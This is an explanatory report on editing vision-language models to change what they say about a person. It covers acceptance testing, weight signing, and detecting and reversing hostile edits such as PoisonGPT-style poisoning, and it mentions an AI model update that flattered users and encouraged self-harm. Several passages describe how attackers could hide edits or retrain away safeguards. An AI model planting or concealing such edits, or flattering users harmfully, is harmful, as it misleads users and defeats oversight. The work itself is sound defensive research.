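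A company is a poor judge of requests to edit its own model, because refusing them saves money and pleasing a powerful person may be convenient. An outside body that hears appeals would help, but it would add delay and more people would see the complaint.

When the right answer is unclear, suppressing a name is safer than storing a new one. Either edit may spread to people who look like the person whose name was edited. If a suppression spreads, the model stops naming some of them, but if a new name spreads, the model calls them by someone else's name.

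### Where to keep the edit

When a company runs the service itself, an external memory is usually the best place for an edit, because the company can delete an entry if Nora withdraws her consent or a request proves false. The main danger is that the system will apply her entry to someone else. SERAC often made this mistake because it used only the text of a question.

VICE, the method that Wang and colleagues developed, also considers the picture. It converts the picture and question into a vector z and finds the stored edit whose vector z\_m is most similar. It applies that edit only if

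zᵀz\_m ≥ θ,

where θ is a fixed threshold. Otherwise the original model answers as if the memory did not exist. With one edit stored for LLaVA-1.5, VICE scored 96.7% on other photos of the edited subject in the VLKEB benchmark, and 99.98% on leaving answers about other pictures unchanged. It applied edits to unrelated pictures more often on another benchmark.

Raising θ should make the system misname fewer strangers and miss more photos of Nora. For names, a company should accept more misses, since a stranger who gets no name suffers less than one who is given Nora's. VICE uses a version of CLIP to compare pictures. A dedicated face recognizer would probably be more accurate, but the memory would hold a face record for everyone who had complained, and a thief who copied it would have a list of people who wanted privacy.

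A company that publishes its weights has to put the edit in the weights, because people who download the model can leave out a separate memory that stores the edit. No part of the model has proved safe to edit for this purpose. Edits near the output caused identity confusion, and edits on the vision side disturbed answers about other pictures. Using MEND on the middle layers did the least damage in tests on one older model, so starting there is reasonable.

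The company should also keep the decision to name people separate from what the model knows. The model could pass each proposed name to other software, which would check who is asking and whether the named person has agreed. The same model could then tell Nora's father her name and withhold it from a stranger, and she could change her mind without another edit. The check would fail if a user got the name out in a form the software didn't recognize. It would also fail on downloaded models, because anyone with the weights can easily disable outside filters (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*).

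### An acceptance test

Before anyone uses an edited model, the developer should check it for the failures that experiments have found. An edit might replace "Petra Lomond" with "Nora Velling", or with no name.

| What to test | What counts as a pass | What a failure would mean |
|---|---|---|
| New photos of Nora from other days and places | The chosen answer | The edit works only for the photos in her complaint |
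| One photo each of 300 lookalikes, and photos of her relatives | Never her name | The edit misnames other people |
| Text questions about Nora, Petra and a third person | The same answers as before | The edit has confused people with each other |
| Multi-step questions about her photo, such as "Would this woman pass a criminal record check?" | Nothing about Petra's conviction | Old facts have survived under the new name |
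| Requests to name other people | As many refusals as before | The edit has weakened the model's refusals |

If the model also draws pictures, the developer should ask it to draw Nora, because the text edits that Gao and colleagues tested rarely changed what models drew.

The lookalike test needs the most photos. If the model gives Nora's name to a share p of lookalikes, the chance that it makes no mistakes in n independent photos is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest error rate that a perfect score leaves plausible:

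p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a developer tests a model on 300 photos of lookalikes and it misnames none of them, the developer can say with 95% confidence that it misnames at most about one lookalike in 100. If the model misnames one, the developer would need about 475 photos to support the same claim.

A perfect score on the 300-photo test is limited evidence, because an edit that misnames one lookalike in 1,000 would pass 74% of the time. The developer would need about 3,000 photos to show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000. On the photo-sharing site with a million pictures, keeping 95% of the names correct meant misnaming no more than one person in 200,000, and testing for that would take about 600,000 photos. A company is unlikely to run a test that large for one pharmacist, so it would be more practical to use her name only in small settings such as her father's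 app, and to give no name on large sites.

The calculation assumes that each photo is a separate test. Thirty photos of each of ten women would be much weaker evidence than one photo of each of 300 women, because the model may treat all the photos of one woman alike. The result also applies only to people like those in the test. A developer could use a face recognizer to pick the volunteers who look most like Nora, but her sister may look more like her than any of them. There are too few relatives for statistics, so the developer should report each relative's results individually, with that person's consent.

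A developer can also pass the test by trying repeatedly. An edit with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing. If a developer makes 14 such edits and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 50%. The developer should therefore use one set of photos to choose among edits and keep another set for a single final test.

New photos of Nora will be scarce. Even if the model gives the chosen answer for all 30 independent photos in a test, it could still be wrong for nearly 10% of her pictures. The test photos should include backgrounds that were missing from her complaint, since Wang and colleagues found that edits could depend on the background.

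The refusal test matters because malicious edits have weakened safety training in text models, and nobody knows how often an ordinary correction to a VLM would do the same. The developer should use photos of people whom the unedited model can name when someone disguises the request. Otherwise a reply such as "I can't identify her" might reflect missing knowledge rather than a refusal. Comparing replies to plain and disguised requests before and after the edit would show whether names have become easier to get.

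A developer who retrains an edited model should retest every edit, including those that failed earlier, because Cheng and colleagues found that the effect of retraining was hard to predict. Retraining all the weights left the success rate at about 99% after 1,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, but cut it from 93% to 24% after 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama2. In one GPT2-XL test, the rate rose from 78% to 81% because some edits that had failed began to work.

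### Records, signatures and hosting sites

If an edit harms someone after release, the company needs to know which version of the model contains it. For each edit, the company should keep a private log of who approved it, the method, the test results and the model version. The public record should contain less detail. Gao and colleagues call for openness about changes to a model, but a stalker who read a notice that the company had removed information about Nora Velling would learn that an older version contained it.

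Leaving Nora's name out of the notice may not be enough to hide her identity. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone with the weights from before and after an edit can identify the person it concerned. On Llama3-8B, the attack picked out more than 99% of the edited subjects from lists of candidates. It worked on ROME and two related editing methods. It also worked on batches of edits, so combining Nora's edit with other people's wouldn't hide her. Anyone who identified her could then ask the older version of the model what the edit had removed.

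The researchers also tested a defense that adds misleading traces to the weight change, and report that it greatly reduced the leak while the edits still worked. All of this work was on text models. Until someone repeats it on VLMs, a company that publishes weights should assume that releasing two versions close together could reveal who asked for a change. The risk is lower on a hosted service, where users never get the weights.

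Signing a model's weights lets users detect tampering. A publisher computes a short code from the model file and signs it with a private key, and anyone who downloads the file can check the signature with the matching public key. Changing a single weight changes the code, so the check would catch an edit made after signing. If people who downloaded the PoisonGPT model had checked for a signature from EleutherAI, they would have found none.

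But a signature shows only who published a file, not whether its facts are true. The attacker could sign his own model under a lookalike name. Signatures also stop matching when people compress or retrain a model, which they often do. Casper and colleagues note that open models often pass through many hands, sometimes in several countries, which makes it hard to say who is responsible for a harm. Each new version would need its own signature and a record of the model it came from.

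In their paper on the dangers of editing, Youssef and colleagues propose three further measures, all untested:

- Someone would verify that a published model really came from the training its publisher describes. Repeating the training is the obvious way to do this, but it is expensive and rarely gives exactly the same weights.
- Developers would build models that lose their general abilities when someone edits them without a private key. Youssef and colleagues accept that this may be hard to achieve.
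- Hosting sites would give a badge and a more prominent place to publishers who declare their edits. This would help honest publishers stand out, but an attacker could leave his edit off the declaration.

Hosting sites often store both the original model and the altered copy, so a simpler check would be to compare the two. ROME changes a single matrix, while ordinary fine-tuning usually changes many. If a publisher says that a model had extensive training on news articles but only one matrix differs from the original, the site has good reason to question that claim. An attacker who knew about the check could add some ordinary training to hide the edit, though that might also weaken the edit.

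### Finding and undoing hostile edits

Several teams have tried to find or undo edits without the attacker's help. Their results depend heavily on the editing method.

| Aim | What the defender needs | Best result | Weakest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect whether a given fact is an edit | The model's internal states or word probabilities, and examples of edits | 98% | 7% |
| Trace the answer that an edit inserted | The altered weights and practice edits | Over 99% | Under 3% |
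| Reverse an edit by removing the strongest parts of a matrix | The altered weights | 94% | 47% |
| Reverse edits with one shared mask | The altered weights and practice edits | 82% | 68% |

The detection figures are F1 scores, which combine the share of edits found with the share of alarms that were correct. They come from *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), which tested classifiers on GPT-J and GPT2-XL. ROME edits were the easiest to find because they make a model unusually confident in the new answer. With the same features, the score for MEND was as low as 54%, although using word probabilities alone raised it to 73%. The 7% score was for MALMEN, a method related to MEND, when the classifier had been trained on a different set of facts. The detector also worked on further-trained versions of a model, even though it had not seen any of the edits in them.

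Even the best detector would struggle to find one lie about Nora. In the 98% result, nearly 99% of the facts it flagged had been edited. If half of the facts in the test were edits, the detector wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the unedited facts. At that rate, checking 10,000 facts would raise about 140 false alarms and perhaps one correct alarm for the lie. Someone would also have to think to include Nora in the check, and she may not know that the model exists.

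Edits can be traced without a list of facts. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a model to take an altered matrix and produce the answer that the edit had inserted. It recovered the answer for 96% of ROME edits to Llama 3 and 91% of those to Qwen2.5, but failed almost completely for AlphaEdit, which leaves a fainter trace of the new answer.

The method finds the new answer but not the person it concerns. If an attacker had changed Nora's occupation to "fraudster", an investigator would learn the word but not that the model applied it to Nora. A second classifier predicted the type of fact the edit had changed. On Llama 3, it was right 92% of the time when there were two possible types, but only 27% when there were 30.

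To reverse an edit, the researchers split the altered matrix W′ into simpler matrices and ordered them from strongest to weakest:

W′ = Σᵢ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ.

An edit has to be strong to override the old answer, so it tends to show up in the first few terms. Dropping up to 15 of these terms restored the original next word for 94% of ROME edits to GPT2-XL, 80% of those to Llama 3 and 63% of those to Qwen2.5, where about a quarter of the edits survived. The lowest rate was 47%, for 1,000 MEMIT edits made to Qwen2.5 together. Each rate is the highest found by trying different numbers of dropped terms, and a defender who didn't know the original answers would have to guess how many to drop.

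Dropping terms can also help show whether a model contains edits at all, because it changes the output of an edited model more than that of an unedited one. On unrelated text, GPT-J gave an average of 2.5 different continuations with edited weights and 1.4 with unedited weights. The gap was smaller for Llama 3, which averaged 1.8 with edited weights and 1.4 with unedited weights.

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, found that many edits depend on the same small set of weights. They trained a mask of zeros and ones on 3,000 edits and multiplied the altered matrix by it, entry by entry, which set 4.5% to 15.3% of the matrix's weights to zero. The mask reversed 68% to 82% of ROME and MEMIT edits that were not used in training, meaning that the old answer became more likely than the new one. The model's top answer matched its original answer in 60% to 78% of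 cases.

The mask could also block new edits. ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38% when the mask was active during editing. A hosting company could use the mask to defend against edits by an outsider with limited access to its system, but someone with a downloaded model could remove it.

The mask works because, as Holmov and colleagues found, the edited signal draws attention away from the old fact but leaves that fact in the model. If a company used ROME to hide Nora's address, someone else might therefore still be able to recover it. A tool that removes hostile edits could also undo her correction and bring back "Petra Lomond", so anyone who cleans a model this way should repeat the acceptance test afterward.

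Edits made through prompts do not change the model's weights. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026), which introduced EditRisk-Bench, found that changing the prompt could partly reverse these edits, especially in larger models, but that the results were unstable.

None of these four papers tested VLMs. A tool that inspects the language model's matrices would find nothing if the attacker changed only the vision side. The detection study also did not cover ordinary fine-tuning, which is the greater concern for private facts about someone like Nora. For now, a site that finds a suspicious VLM is better off restoring the original file than trying to repair the altered one.

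### Altering photos before posting them

People can also try to make their photos useless for training. Miao, Jia and colleagues (2026) ran the experiments in which fine-tuned VLMs revealed people's names, partners and possessions, and designed a defense against that attack, *DP²-VL*. It changes the brightness values in a photo by at most 8 steps out of 255, which people can hardly see. The method searches for changes that push the vectors a VLM computes from the photo away from the original vectors and towards their negatives. A model trained on altered photos of Nora then links her name to the wrong vectors, and an ordinary snapshot of her doesn't produce those vectors.

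The table shows how often LLaVA-1.5 identified the person after fine-tuning. The brief prompts asked for a description of the picture, and the complex ones asked about the person more directly.

| Share of training photos altered | Identified with brief prompts | Identified with complex prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 95.2% |
| 20% | 84.6% | 89.1% |
| 40% | 83.6% | 85.1% |
| 60% | 58.6% | 76.0% |
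| 80% | 50.7% | 66.5% |
| All | 2.1% | 7.2% |

The protection is strong only when the attacker has no unaltered photos of the person. If one training photo in five was unaltered, the model still identified the person at least half the time. Nora's campaign pictures are already online, and she can't alter the photos her friends take. A photo-sharing site could protect more people by altering every upload, but unaltered copies of earlier uploads would still be available.

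An attacker can also weaken the protection by processing the photos first. When every photo was altered, heavy blurring raised identification with brief prompts from 2% to 32%. Cleaning the photos with an image-generating model raised it to 28%. Both figures are far below 94%, so the defense still made the attack much less reliable.

These results may be somewhat optimistic. In the fully altered training sets, the synthetic photos of each person appear to have been altered too. A real attacker would make his own synthetic photos and leave them unaltered, though he would have to start from altered photos. The method also worked on Qwen-VL and MiniGPT-v2, which identified 3% and 5% of people with brief prompts. But Miao and colleagues made separate photos for each model, and Nora wouldn't know which model an attacker would choose.

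Altered photos don't remove anything a model has already learned, and they can't stop someone from attaching a false fact to Nora's name in text. Miao and colleagues did not test them against a labelled photo in a prompt, a face index or a single model edit. Altered photos could also interfere with edits Nora wants. If her father's app learned her face from them, it might not recognize her in person, so she would have to give it unaltered ones.

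### Once people have copied the weights

A company can withdraw or repair a model that runs on its own service. In April 2025, OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update flattered users too much and encouraged self-harm. It could not have replaced every copy of gpt-oss-120b in this way, because that is an open-weight model that, according to Casper and colleagues, people download more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could stop offering the file, but existing copies would keep working.

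The best time to protect people is therefore before release. Casper and colleagues discuss staged release, in which a developer offers limited access and watches for problems before publishing the weights. A company could use that period to take requests from people like Nora and run the acceptance test, though this would help only those who found out about the model in time.

Developers could also leave private people out of the training data. Casper and colleagues report that removing material on whole scientific fields has made models harder to retrain for harmful uses, while removing narrower topics has worked less well. One person is a very narrow topic, so although a model trained without data on Nora couldn't reveal what it had never learned, anyone with her name and a few photos could add her later.

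Developers can make harmful retraining slower and more expensive, but Casper and colleagues conclude that enough of it can undo the safeguards in any model. Once that happens, most remaining options depend on other people's cooperation. A hosting site can delete an altered model that generates text calling Nora a fraudster, and services that use the model can replace it. But the customer who altered the model can still run his own copy and share it, and Nora has no technical way to make him delete it.
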